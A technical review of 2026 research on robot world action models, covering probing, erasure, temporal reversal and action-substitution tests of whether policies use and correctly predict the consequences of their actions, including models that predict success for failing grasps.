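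Horizon Stability is supposed to be the probability that an active feature is still active some steps later. A probability can't exceed 1, but the reported averages are 23.3 for Fast-WAM and 27.6 for X-VLA, so those values must have been calculated some other way. The measure has little weight in the LIBERO classifier, which limits the effect of this discrepancy.

Molinari and colleagues' results for OpenVLA are compatible with the near-absence of predictive features in VLAs. A linear probe adds up thousands of small contributions, so it can forecast a scene change even if no single feature is about the future. If those contributions come from the coming command and the stage of the task, the sparse-autoencoder method would classify the features behind them as reactive.

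Mai and colleagues also tested whether predictive features are associated with better behaviour by forecasting the outcome of each episode with and without them. Leaving out the predictive features of the action stream made forecasts of task success worse, but made forecasts of how far the robot disturbed the wrong objects considerably better. They call this evidence associative and say that a causal claim would require changing the features while the robot runs. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) describes an intervention of this kind, which erases future information from the layers of Fast-WAM that feed its actions.

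## Deleting or corrupting the predicted future

A probe can find a forecast in a policy's hidden states even if the policy never uses it to choose actions. To test whether the policy uses it, an experimenter has to delete or corrupt the forecast while the policy runs and see whether the commands change. If the robot still reaches for a cup in the same way, the policy probably wasn't using the forecast. If the reach changes, the experimenter still has to show that damage to the forecast caused the change, because editing hidden states can also disturb other information stored in the same place.

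### What video training adds to Fast-WAM

Fast-WAM couples two 30-layer networks. The video network began as a pretrained video generator, and the action network produces the robot's action chunk. Both learn by denoising, which means refining random noise in steps. The video network learns to produce the future camera images in a compressed form called latents, and the action network learns to produce the demonstrator's commands. Throughout training, an attention mask, which fixes what each part of the model can read, hides the future images from the action network, so the robot can run without them. The video network processes the current image once, and the action network reads the resulting features at every layer.

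*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy that acts without first imagining the future performs about as well as versions that do imagine it, while removing the video training reduces performance much more. The paper suggests that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns. This explanation assumes that the action network uses the information that video training adds to the features, and *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* describes a test of that assumption.

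The researchers trained two copies of the model on the same data. One learned to predict future images as well as actions, and the other learned only actions. At each layer l, they fitted a linear probe that predicts the coming change in the scene from the video network's features, and subtracted one score from the other:

ΔR²_l = R²_l (with future training) − R²_l (without)

If the probe explains 80% of the variance in one copy and 65% in the other, the R² gap is 0.15. Subtracting removes what a probe could predict from a network without future training. The researchers used 800 moments from 100 LIBERO episodes and scored each probe only on episodes it had not trained on. The gap was small in the early layers and grew with depth.

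This comparison isolates the effect of future training, which the OpenVLA study's comparison with raw image embeddings could not do. As in that study, though, the probe may be computing the forecast itself from better information about the stage of the task. The copy with future training succeeds more often on LIBERO (97.6% against 81.9%).

To see which features the action network depends on, the researchers computed gradients, which measure how much the action error would change if a feature changed slightly. They kept the eight directions, out of 3,072, to which the action error was most sensitive. They then tested how well a probe could predict the main component of the scene change from those eight directions alone, and compared the result with that from eight random directions drawn to match the spread of the features.

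| Layer | All features | Eight random directions | Eight action-sensitive directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

In deep layers, the directions that matter most for the action carry less information about the future than random ones. The researchers conclude that the action network barely reads the predictive information. That seems too strong on this evidence alone, since an R² of 0.41 from eight directions is well above zero. Gradients also describe only small changes, and removing a feature with a small gradient can still have a large effect. The researchers therefore also removed the predictive information.

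### Erasing the residual future

The researchers erased only what they call the residual future, rather than everything that predicts the scene change. Most of that change comes from the arm, so erasing all of it would also remove the features that carry the arm's planned motion to the action network. Losing that plan would change the commands whether or not the network had a forecast. Their procedure has four steps.

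1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the scene change Δz from the demonstrator's action chunk a and the robot's joint state s, and keep what it fails to explain: r = Δz − W[a; s].
2. Find the directions in a layer's features from which a linear predictor can recover r. Remove them, fit a new predictor to what remains, remove its directions too, and continue. This yields between 128 and 192 directions.
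3. While the policy runs, replace each feature's value along those directions with the average value, so that it no longer varies from one scene to another.
4. Compare the resulting action chunk with the one the untouched policy produces.

The edit covers four consecutive layers at a time and changes only the copies of the features that the action network reads. The video network runs as before.

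Fast-WAM builds each action chunk from random noise, so a new draw of noise gives a slightly different chunk. To judge the size of the change caused by erasure, the researchers divided the typical shift in the commands by the typical difference between two noise draws. A value of 0.44 means that erasure moved the commands 44% as far as redrawing the noise would have.

The other safeguard is a random-direction control. Flattening more than a hundred directions in four layers could disturb the action network whatever those directions encode. So the researchers also erased the same number of random directions, again chosen to match the spread of the features. Only the excess over this control can count as evidence that the residual future matters. For Fast-WAM, the two kinds of erasure gave these shifts:

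| Layers erased | Residual future | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Erasing the residual future shifted the commands less than a fresh draw of noise did, except in the last four layers. There it shifted them slightly more, but random erasure shifted them nearly as much. Erasing the residual future also increased the commands' error relative to the demonstrator's by 11% to 35%, while random erasure increased it by 1% to 34%.

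Erasing the future had a larger effect than the control erasure in every row, and almost twice the effect in layers 18 to 21. They call the two kinds of erasure nearly indistinguishable, which is fair for layers 22 to 25 but understates the difference in layers 18 to 21. The results are slightly more consistent with a policy that uses the residual future than with one that ignores it.

The method could also miss a real dependence for two reasons. It removes only what a linear predictor can recover, so a nonlinear relationship would survive. It also erases only four layers at a time and leaves the other 26 intact. If the video network repeats the same information across layers, the action network can get it from those 26, and erasing any single window will have little effect. Erasing all the layers at once, with a matching random control, would be a stricter test of the claim that Fast-WAM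 does not use information about the future.

### A policy that does read it

The researchers then built RelayWAM, which adds transition layers between the two networks, starting at layer 14. These layers keep one vector for each command in the chunk. At each depth, the vector collects information from the video features, guided by the instruction, the joint state and the current draft of the command, and the action network can read the result directly. The added layers account for about 35 million of the model's 6 billion parameters and don't generate any future images.

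The same erasure shifts RelayWAM's commands markedly between layers 12 and 20. A four-layer window centred just above layer 12 already includes the first transition layer, so the effect begins about where it should if the new layers connect the prediction to the commands. The contrast with Fast-WAM is good evidence that the erased directions can matter to a policy with a suitable connection. The size of the contrast is harder to interpret because each policy's shift is divided by its own variation between noise draws. If RelayWAM's commands vary less from draw to draw, the same physical shift will produce a larger number. Comparing the erasure with random erasure within each policy avoids this problem because both shifts have the same divisor.

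The researchers tested both policies, without further training, on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that changes the camera, lighting, background, layout and other conditions. Fast-WAM succeeded in 51.50% of episodes and RelayWAM in 72.03%. To find out how much of the difference involved prediction, they trained policies with both future training and transition layers, with only one of them, and with neither. The last column gives results on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO that also changes the tasks.

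| Future training | Transition layers | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 81.9% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| yes | no | 97.6% | 51.5% | 40.7% |
| no | yes | 96.3% | 56.4% | 39.8% |
| yes | yes | 98.2% | 72.0% | 44.7% |

On LIBERO-Plus, future training adds 5.2 points without the transition layers and 15.6 points with them. The extra 10.4 points appear only when the two are combined, as expected if the transition layers pass on information the model learned to encode through future training. But the transition layers add 10.1 points even in a model that never learned to predict images, so part of RelayWAM's advantage does not come from forecasts. The pattern is much weaker on LIBERO-PRO, where future training adds 3.7 points without the transition layers and 4.9 with them. Retraining the same four models could plausibly change these gains by more than the 1.2-point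 difference between them.

On a physical arm picking artificial apples, RelayWAM succeeded in 70% of 20 trials under coloured lights and Fast-WAM in 15%. The difference is large for a small experiment, but the experiment compares whole policies, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the forecast and how much from the extra layers.

### What the erasure can't reach

Subtracting what the action explains removes much of the action's own effect. In the conveyor belt example, the cup moves by a + b, where a is the push and b is the belt's movement. A regression on the action recovers a and leaves r = b. Erasing r then deletes the forecast of the belt's movement but leaves the forecast of the push intact, so it mostly fails to test whether the policy uses predictions of what its own commands will do.

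Some of the action's effect stays in the residual. In the earlier example of a cup that the gripper holds only half the time, a linear rule explains half the variance of the cup's movement and leaves the other half in the residual. So the erasure tests forecasts of effects that depend on both the command and the situation, but it can't distinguish them from forecasts of belts, passing people and other outside causes, because it deletes them all together.

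The network's design sets a more basic limit, because the video features at each position can draw on other video features but never on the action network. For a given image and instruction, the video network produces the same features whether the robot is about to lift the cup or knock it over. Whatever those features encode about the future is therefore a passive prediction. The transition layers in RelayWAM take the current draft of the command as an input, so they could in principle combine it with the video features to predict its consequences. But they are trained only to reduce the action error, not to predict those consequences correctly.

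Even a large shift after erasing the predicted future would show only that a policy uses a forecast, not whether the forecast concerns the policy's own commands.

### Blurring the future and running it backwards

Some WAMs generate future images while the robot runs, so an experimenter can tamper with those images. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, after comparing six ways of connecting video and action prediction within one framework.

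Four of the six designs form two matched pairs. The Joint policy predicts video and actions together, while its partner predicts them separately. The Bidirectional policy lets video and actions read each other, while its partner lets only the video read the actions. The policies in each pair differ in whether the action part can read the generated future. On LIBERO-Plus, the policies that could read it scored 16.14 and 14.93 points higher than their partners. On RoboCasa-GR1, where a simulated humanoid does tabletop tasks under the conditions it trained on, they scored 2.33 and 4.00 points lower.

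Tang and colleagues point out that these are separately trained policies, so the comparison can't show that a generated future changes what a given policy does. They therefore edited the futures inside Joint and Bidirectional, which each generate an earlier and a later future slot. In content corruption, they mixed each slot with up to half noise while keeping its overall average and spread the same. In temporal reversal, they swapped the two slots during the last quarter, the last half or all of the denoising process. Neither edit changed the current image.

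| Edit at full strength | Conditions | Change in actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content corruption | familiar and shifted | under 1% | not substantial |
| Temporal reversal | familiar (RoboCasa-GR1) | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| Temporal reversal | shifted (LIBERO-Plus) | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

The paper reports losses of success with a percent sign, which could mean percentage points or a percentage of the original success rate. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time, a loss of 30 points leaves 40%, while a loss of 30 per cent leaves 49%. The losses are almost certainly in points, because elsewhere the paper gives the difference between success rates of 79.84% and 77.33% as 2.51%. The changes in actions are ordinary percentages that measure how much the commands changed.

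Grasping has narrow tolerances, which may explain how a 2.4% shift in the commands lowers success by up to 11 points. A small error in the hand's position can make it push a cup away instead of holding it.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on the temporal organisation of the predicted future and largely tolerate errors in its content. The reversal result establishes that the running policies use their generated futures, and it avoids the difficulties of a null result. The conclusion about content is less secure. A policy that learns by denoising is trained on noisy futures throughout, so half-strength noise resembles its training data, but it is never trained on a future with its slots in the wrong order. Reversal is also more misleading than noise, because it makes the forecast wrong instead of vaguer.

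Suppose a policy simply reads its commands off the predicted positions of a cup. The cup is at 0, and the forecast puts it at 1 in the earlier slot and at 2 in the later one, so the matching commands are +1 and +1. Reversing the slots makes the forecast run from 0 to 2 and back to 1, and the matching commands become +2 and −1. The policy still responds to the content of each slot as it should. Its commands change because reversal changes which content comes first, so sensitivity to order and sensitivity to content can be the same thing here.

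Giving the policy a future from a different task, with its frames in the right order, would separate these explanations. If only the order matters, the robot should still do its own task. That outcome seems unlikely, and the noise experiment doesn't make it more likely.

A natural explanation for the larger effect under shifted conditions is that the policy relies more on the video model's forecast when the camera has moved or the lighting has changed. When the scene looks like the training data, the current image is enough to choose a command, and the forecast adds little. The noise did not hurt more under shift, as it should have if the policy were just more fragile there in general.

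The same study includes an experiment on policies that receive one past frame and the current frame. The experimenters replaced either or both with earlier frames from the same episode. Success fell much more for policies whose image encoder processes the frames together than for policies whose encoder handles each frame separately. This shows that policies that process frames together depend on the motion visible between observed frames. Like the other experiments, this one disturbs timing, but it changes only the policy's observations, so it does not test whether the policy uses a forecast.

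Tang and colleagues also varied the training objectives. Imitation alone reached 77.96% success on LIBERO-Plus. Adding video generation, which trains a passive predictor, raised this to 81.22%. Adding forward dynamics, which trains a forward model, gave only a marginal gain. The researchers suspect that with limited data the network learns shortcuts specific to the recordings, which fits the earlier point that demonstrations seldom vary the command enough to make it informative. When they introduced the dynamics objectives only in the last fifth of training, success rose to 83.15%, but this schedule added both inverse and forward dynamics, so we can't attribute the gain to the forward model alone.

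### Whether a robot needs to imagine while it runs

Fast-WAM's designers found that skipping the imagined future reduces performance only slightly, while the Samsung group found that policies which read it do much better under shift. Differences in test conditions explain most of this apparent disagreement. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one architecture that differed only in whether the action network could read the future positions. The versions scored within a point of each other under familiar conditions, but the one that could read the future led by 14 points on LIBERO-Plus and by 8 points with ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50.

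In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap on DROID, a large and varied collection of real-robot demonstrations. They compared a policy in the style of Fast-WAM with an inverse-dynamics policy, an imagine-then-execute design, on tasks in unfamiliar environments. Both policies used the same video model and the same size of action network.

| Study and test | Can't read the future | Can read the future |
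|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, LIBERO | 96.85% | 97.75% |
| Zhou and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus | 53.75% | 67.72% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, LIBERO-PRO | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, DROID simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, DROID real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In 60 real-robot trials per policy, the policy without a predicted future succeeded 8 times and the policy with one 48 times. The policy without one sometimes handled objects that the instruction didn't mention, or gave up on the target after a missed grasp. It may have trained poorly on DROID, which could explain some of the gap. On LIBERO-PRO, where both policies work reasonably well, the policy with a predicted future leads by 7.1 points, and the lead falls to 3.1 when the video model and the action network are trained one after the other.

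Two smaller reports support the same conclusion. *GlanceWAM* (2026) attributes a 7.8% gain on simulated kitchen tasks to foresight at run time, in a comparison that keeps the architecture fixed. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) reports lower success on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, when a mask stops the action network from reading future positions.

The evidence is weaker for policies built on vision-language models. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction in four ways to a VLA that scored 71.8% on LIBERO-Plus. The version that discards its predictor after training reached 74.1%. The three versions that keep some predictive component at run time reached 72.9%, 74.7% and 76.2%, so keeping it helped in two of three cases, by 0.6 and 2.1 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because published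 scores for Fast-WAM alone range from 49.1% to 53.75% on this benchmark.

High success under shift is not generally a sign of prediction either. In the tables Zhou and colleagues compiled, the VLA π0.5 scores 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, well above every WAM they tested. π0.5 generates no future images, but it was pretrained at large scale on robot data. RelayWAM also outscores OpenWAM-α, which generates future images as it acts, by 72.0% to 69.2%.

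### How much of a future is enough

Even where reading the predicted future helps, the policy doesn't seem to need a finished picture of it. Zhou and colleagues took a trained policy that normally denoises the future in ten passes and stopped the video network early. With a single pass, the network's input at the future positions is pure noise. Yet on one LIBERO suite, the policy with one pass scored 8.2 to 89.8 points higher than the policy without future positions, depending on the test. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points and slightly lowered the score in one test.

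The researchers then trained a policy, Simple-WAM, to always stop after one pass. It scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.7% for the policy that completes the images, and ran nearly four times as fast. They suggest that a changed camera or background corrupts the images that a full policy generates, which can't happen when the future is left as noise.

The single pass could help because it forms a forecast in the hidden states, or merely because extra positions give the network more room to compute. A control makes the second explanation less likely. When the researchers replaced the noise, average success over three kinds of test fell from 94.2% to 54.9% with zeros and 52.7% with learned vectors. So the extra positions help only if they hold the kind of input that the video network learned to denoise. This is indirect evidence for a forecast, since video networks turn that kind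 of input into future scenes, but the researchers did not probe the hidden states in this experiment.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, made almost the same change with an earlier version of the video model, but success on LIBERO-Plus rose much less, from 53.6% to 58.5%. It reached 76.7% only when they also trained the network to match a compact code for what changes between the current and the future image. The different video model and training recipe could explain some of the difference between the two results. If the code is responsible for the larger gain, a generic forecast of the scene helps the action network little until training directs it towards the changes that handling produces.

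A policy can manage without a detailed forecast and still go wrong when given a false one, so the finding that noise is enough is compatible with the damage that reversal does in the Samsung study.

### An inverse model would pass these tests

Erasing, corrupting or reversing the predicted future tests whether a policy's actions depend on that future. An inverse model's actions do, because it computes them from the future it receives. Deleting that future removes the input it needs, and reversing the future makes the model output the wrong commands. An imagine-then-execute policy can therefore show strong effects on every test in this section without a forward model.

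The inverse-dynamics policy on DROID is one example. Its action network trains on real future images from the demonstrations but receives generated images when it runs.

One result in the study by Zhou and colleagues also looks like inverse modelling. They withheld whole groups of tasks from training, then showed the video network footage of those tasks without commands. Success on the withheld tasks rose from 6.25% to 69.90% in the policy that could read the predicted future, but only from 2.10% to 5.90% in the one that couldn't. Because the footage contained no commands, it can't have taught the policy what its commands do. It taught the video network what the new tasks look like, and the action network used what it had learned from other tasks to choose commands to match the predicted scene.

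Kapoor and colleagues explain the benefit in similar terms. Often several futures are possible, and the policy must select one. If a vase stands between the hand and the cup, the demonstrators may have reached around it on either side, and a policy that averages the two paths will hit the vase. In their policy, iWAM, a single pass over random noise is enough to select a future, because each draw of noise corresponds to one of the possibilities. During training, they run the demonstrated future backwards through the video model to find the noise that would have produced it, so that the features match the demonstrator's commands. On this account, the predicted future works as a plan, and the action network finds a way to bring it about.

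*Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about when such a plan is useful. Over 500 trials on a real robot, when the policy couldn't read its imagined future, its failures tended to happen while it was searching for and approaching objects. When it could, a larger share of the remaining failures happened during contact. These are shares of failures, so they don't show that contact became harder. When the researchers perturbed different parts of the imagined future, searching and approaching suffered most from damage to the middle and distant parts, while grasping and placing suffered most from damage to the nearest part.

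The predicted distant future seems to help the hand reach the object, as a goal would. The sensitivity during grasping is more interesting because the robot's commands are then changing the object, so a forecast of the next moment could include the grip's effect on it. But the forecast could equally be a picture of the next pose for the hand to copy. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the command and check whether the forecast changes too.

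## Substituting a different action and checking the predicted future

Substituting a different action tests whether a policy's predicted future depends on its commands, whereas deleting or reversing that future shows whether the commands depend on it.

### The protocol

Suppose a robot's gripper has closed around a cup, and the policy's next action chunk lifts it. The experimenters save the camera images, the joint readings, the instruction and, in a simulator, the full physical state. They write a second chunk that is the same except that the gripper opens halfway through the lift. The model predicts a future for each chunk. The simulator then runs each chunk from the saved state to produce the actual outcome. On a physical robot, somebody has to put the cup back by hand, so the two starting points match only approximately.

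Both action chunks should get the same random noise, since a new draw would change the video by itself. As in the erasure experiments, the amount the video changes between two noise draws is a useful baseline for judging the action's effect. The prediction also has to extend far enough to include that effect. If the gripper opens at the twentieth command, a prediction that covers only sixteen commands ends before the cup falls.

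The comparison also has to score the cup separately, because a score averaged over the whole scene may mostly reflect the arm, as with the OpenVLA probes.

### Sensitivity and correctness

The protocol scores both sensitivity (how much the prediction changes when the action changes) and correctness (whether it changes in the way the world does). The cup on a line shows how much the two scores can differ. The policy has only ever pushed right, the table is still, and each of the four models below fits the policy's experience perfectly. Sensitivity here is the average difference between pairs of forecasts, and correctness is measured by error, the average distance between the forecasts and what the cup did.

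| Command a | Cup's actual movement | Always +1 | a squared | 2 − a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Sensitivity | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Average error | | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |

The rule "2 − a" is exactly as sensitive to the action as the real outcome is, but it predicts that a push to the left sends the cup further right. Its average error is twice that of the passive predictor, which ignores the command. A sensitivity test can therefore show that a model is wrong, but not that it is right. A model that predicts the same future for two actions with different outcomes must be wrong about at least one of them, but a model that predicts different futures may still be wrong about both.

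### SelfWAM

*SelfWAM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds one connection to the design of Fast-WAM, whose video network never receives a command. During training, this connection lets the video network read a clean copy of the demonstrator's action chunk while it learns to generate the images that followed. The action network can't read that copy, which contains the actions it is learning to predict, or the future images.

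In about one in ten training examples, the video network predicts a self-mask instead of ordinary images. The self-mask is a silhouette marking which pixels belong to the robot. It leaves out colour, lighting and background and shows only the robot's visible shape, which the commands largely determine.

To measure dependence on the action, the researchers fixed the starting observation and the noise, and varied only the action chunk. They used a score called Action Following from WorldArena, a benchmark for robot world models. A separate image network, CLIP, turns each predicted video into a vector f, and the score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of the M videos:

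S = average over pairs i < j of (1 − cos(f_i, f_j))

Fast-WAM scored 0.0000, SelfWAM without the self-masks scored 0.0181, and the full SelfWAM scored 0.0184. Fast-WAM had to score zero because its video network receives no action, so the same image and noise always produce the same video. SelfWAM's nonzero score shows that its video network uses the action.

It is hard to tell whether 0.0184 is large without the same score for simulator videos of the same substituted chunks. It means that the vectors for two predicted futures had an average cosine of about 0.98, but the real futures would also look alike, since they share a table, a background and most of an arm. If the simulator videos also scored about 0.018, SelfWAM would be reacting by the right amount, and if they scored 0.05, it would be reacting too little. Pan and colleagues write that the metric measures sensitivity, not physical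 correctness.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing correctness. They added an offset to the demonstrated joint angles that grew to 0.10 radians, about six degrees, over the first eight of 32 steps and then stayed constant. For a joint half a metre from the hand, the full offset moves the hand about five centimetres. They chose offsets that move the arm up, down, left or right in the overhead view, and compared the predicted silhouettes with the motion in the simulator. SelfWAM's silhouette moved in the commanded direction, while the version without action input hardly changed. They also blended a chunk of actions that holds the arm still with the demonstrated chunk. As the blend changed, SelfWAM's predicted images moved steadily from one outcome towards the other.

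The researchers present both results as pictures, without an error score, but the results are still good evidence that SelfWAM has learned how joint commands move the robot's body in the image. This is a real sensorimotor regularity, but it is the easiest part of the problem because it is mostly geometry. The arm's silhouette can be perfect in a video where the cup behaves in a physically impossible way. The paper's stated limitations include the lack of any explicit model of contact or force.

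SelfWAM also predicts recorded videos more accurately than Fast-WAM. On 275 demonstrations, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, was 32.79 decibels against Fast-WAM's 29.24, or less than half the squared error. Some advantage is expected, because SelfWAM receives the command as input and Fast-WAM has to infer it. But the demonstrations came from the training data, and every command in them was the one the operator gave. The rule "2 − a" would also score perfectly on such a test, so the result doesn't show whether SelfWAM correctly predicts the effects of a different command.

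SelfWAM's predictions depend on the action input, but the robot doesn't use them to choose its actions. When SelfWAM runs, the action network works from the current observation alone, and the video network generates a future only on request. Adding the action input without the self-masks lowered average success on RoboTwin 2.0 from 91.84% to 90.80%, and adding the masks raised it to 92.62%. These differences are small enough that retraining the models could change their order.

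### Why demonstrations teach a model to expect success

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each situation in the training data comes with only one action, a success predictor that ignores the action can fit the data as well as one that uses it. The always-right policy showed the same for predictions of the cup's movement.

Demonstrations add a second problem, because they all succeed. Even if operators grasp a cup in fifty different ways, it ends up in the hand every time. A model trained on those recordings has to learn where each command moves the arm, because the arm's path varies, but it never has to learn that a grasp can miss. Given a command that closes the hand beside the cup, it may well predict the hand's position correctly and still show the cup rising with it.

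As a remedy, the proof suggests training on pairs of examples from the same situation, where one action succeeded and a different action failed. A predictor that ignores the action must give both examples the same probability of success, p. Its combined loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can give the success 0.88 and the failure 0.12, for a combined loss of about 0.25. The more common such pairs are, the more using the action can reduce the loss. If 100 training examples include five such pairs, ignoring the action adds at least 0.07 to the average loss per example, and if they include none, it can add nothing.

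As Xu and colleagues point out, the proof shows only that a model could ignore the action without penalty. A real network shares its weights across many situations, so it might learn what a bad grasp does from related cases, but this has to be tested.

### What released models predict for actions that fail

Xu and colleagues ran the full protocol on published world models. They took successful LIBERO demonstrations and altered the actions from some point onwards in six ways: overshooting the approach, slipping while carrying, shaking at contact, gripping too weakly, releasing too early and tilting the wrist. They applied each alteration at several strengths. Because altered actions don't always cause failure, they ran every altered sequence in a simulator to see which ones failed. On LIBERO's Goal suite, this gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes for testing.

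The main model was Cosmos Policy. For each test case, the researchers gave it the frame just before the actions diverged. Keeping the instruction and noise the same, they had it predict one future state for the original action chunk and another for the altered one, then a value for each state. A high value means the model predicts success.

| Model | Failures valued above 0.5 | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, original actions | AUROC |
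|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Cosmos Policy | 79.1% | 0.601 | 0.603 | 0.497 |
| After more training on the official data | 79.5% | 0.602 | 0.605 | 0.495 |
| After training on altered replays as well | 30.2% | 0.300 | 0.582 | 0.743 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The released model's values for failing and succeeding actions differ by 0.002. In planning mode, Cosmos Policy ranks candidate movements by these values, so it uses a prediction that hardly depends on its actions. If the candidates differed in the way these test actions do, the ranking would be close to random.

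Success-only data can't be the whole explanation, because the official training data include 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records. Showing the model those failures more often left the 79% almost unchanged, at 78.3%. The optimism may also come partly from memory, because most of the test failures came from demonstrations in the official data, so the model had been trained on how those episodes ended. The released model gave a value above 0.5 to only 26.4% of the 53 failures from demonstrations it had not been trained on. Those 53 failures come from just three demonstrations, so this is weak evidence at best.

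The share of failures valued above 0.5 can mislead in the other direction. On LIBERO's Long suite, the released model valued only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also gave 99.7% of successes a value of 0.5 or less. The training target probably explains this. For a successful episode, the target shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so it is about 0.5 with 69 steps left. If the steps are single commands, a robot that will certainly succeed in 100 steps has a target of about 0.37. A fixed threshold of 0.5 then measures the length of the task as much as the expected outcome. The difference in value between two actions from the same moment is a better test.

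Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm that picks up and places a cup, using a different model, Ctrl-World, which predicts video. They compared each predicted ending with two recorded images, one from the successful execution and one from the failed one, and counted the prediction as optimistic if it was closer to the success. The model was optimistic about 27 of 30 held-out failures after training on successful demonstrations alone, and about 10 of 30 after training on failures too. In one example, the robot lets go of the cup, but the model trained only on successes shows it still in the hand.

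Image distance exaggerates the problem somewhat. Three non-authors judged predictions for 15 of the failing actions without knowing which model had made them. They saw success in 8 of the 15 predictions from the model before repair, compared with 13 by the distance measure. After repair they saw success in none, compared with 6 by the distance measure. Eight false successes out of 15 is still a serious failure for a model meant to predict consequences, but the 90% figure from the distance measure probably overstates the share of predicted futures that a person would call successful.

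Other groups have shown world models that do predict failures. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), small changes to LIBERO actions led a fine-tuned model to predict missed grasps and contorted arm poses. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) gives similar examples with erroneous actions. These hand-picked videos don't show how often the models predict failures, but they suggest that optimism depends on the training data and is not built into this kind of model.

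### Training on failures, and FACT

In *FACT* (2026), Peng, Liang and colleagues designed a WAM around this problem. Like SelfWAM, it predicts future video from a clean copy of the action, and its action output does not depend on that prediction. It also predicts a value for task progress. Failed attempts accurately record what their commands did, so FACT uses them to train the model to predict video and a lowered progress value, but leaves them out of the imitation objective.

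Peng and colleagues report that this training makes the model less likely to predict success after a bad action, and that performance improves as they add failure data. FACT can also sample several candidate actions at run time and rank them by predicted progress. With this option on, the robot's choice depends on a prediction that depends on the action, which is not true of SelfWAM. The quality of the ranking depends on how well the model can tell good candidates from bad ones, so the kind of failure data matters.

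Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of failure data on Cosmos Policy. They trained one copy of the model on 140 failures that the policy had produced itself and another on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations, with the same number per task in both sets. The gap in value between successful and failing actions was 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures and 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations. This is the result expected from the argument about pairs, since an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success and the policy's own failures mostly don't.

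The test favoured the altered demonstrations, though, because the held-out failures came from the same six alterations at the same strengths. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training and tested on it, the results were uneven. Optimism about weak grips fell from 60% to between 24% and 40% in one test group, while optimism about wrist tilts rose from 57.6% to 69.7%. The model had learned the effects of some bad actions but not a general rule for all of them. Xu and colleagues also note that the comparison isn't an evaluation of FACT, which differs from their method in both design and data.

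Better predictions did not improve the robot's task performance. The success rate across the four LIBERO suites fell from 98.65% for the released model to 96.55% after repair, which is roughly the rate after an equal amount of extra training on ordinary data. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, an early version of the repair reduced successful drawer openings from 28 out of 30 to 17 out of 30.

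The value and the predicted images also improved by different amounts. In one set of 231 failures, the share with an optimistic value fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share with an optimistic image fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. For wrist tilts, the value usually indicated failure while the image usually still looked like success. An experimenter would therefore reach a different conclusion about what the model predicts from the value alone than from the images alone.

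### Scores that use random or shuffled actions

Running every substituted action takes many trials, so developers often use scores that need only recordings. Google DeepMind used an early one for Genie, its 2024 model that generates playable worlds. The designers generated each clip twice, once with the actions inferred from the real clip and once with random actions, and measured how much closer the first version came to the real clip. A model that ignores actions does equally well both times and scores zero. Genie learned its actions from unlabelled video. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action Conditioned World Models* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that robotics developers have also adopted this approach because labelled data are expensive. The inferred actions are codes, not motor commands, so a robot can't simply execute a substitute to check the prediction.

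Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, measure the model's one-step error with the true actions, then again after shuffling the actions among the examples in a batch. They divide the second error by the first to get the action shuffle ratio. If it is below 1.1, they treat the model as ignoring the actions.

A ratio near 1 can also occur because the actions in the data vary little. Suppose the cup moves by a, plus random noise with variance 0.1, and the model has learned the true rule. With correct actions, its mean squared error is 0.1. Shuffling the actions adds twice their variance to the error. If the recordings contain equal numbers of left and right pushes, that variance is 1 and the ratio is 21. If 99 pushes in 100 go right, the variance is about 0.04 and the ratio is about 1.8. If 999 in 1,000 go right, the ratio is about 1.08, and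 a perfect forward model looks as if it ignores its actions. Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the same model can get very different ratios.

These scores give some evidence of correctness, because a model scores well only if its prediction for the recorded action is closer to the recorded future than its prediction for a random action. But they don't measure whether the prediction for the random action is correct. A model that predicted the right image for the recorded action and static for every other action would have an excellent ratio.

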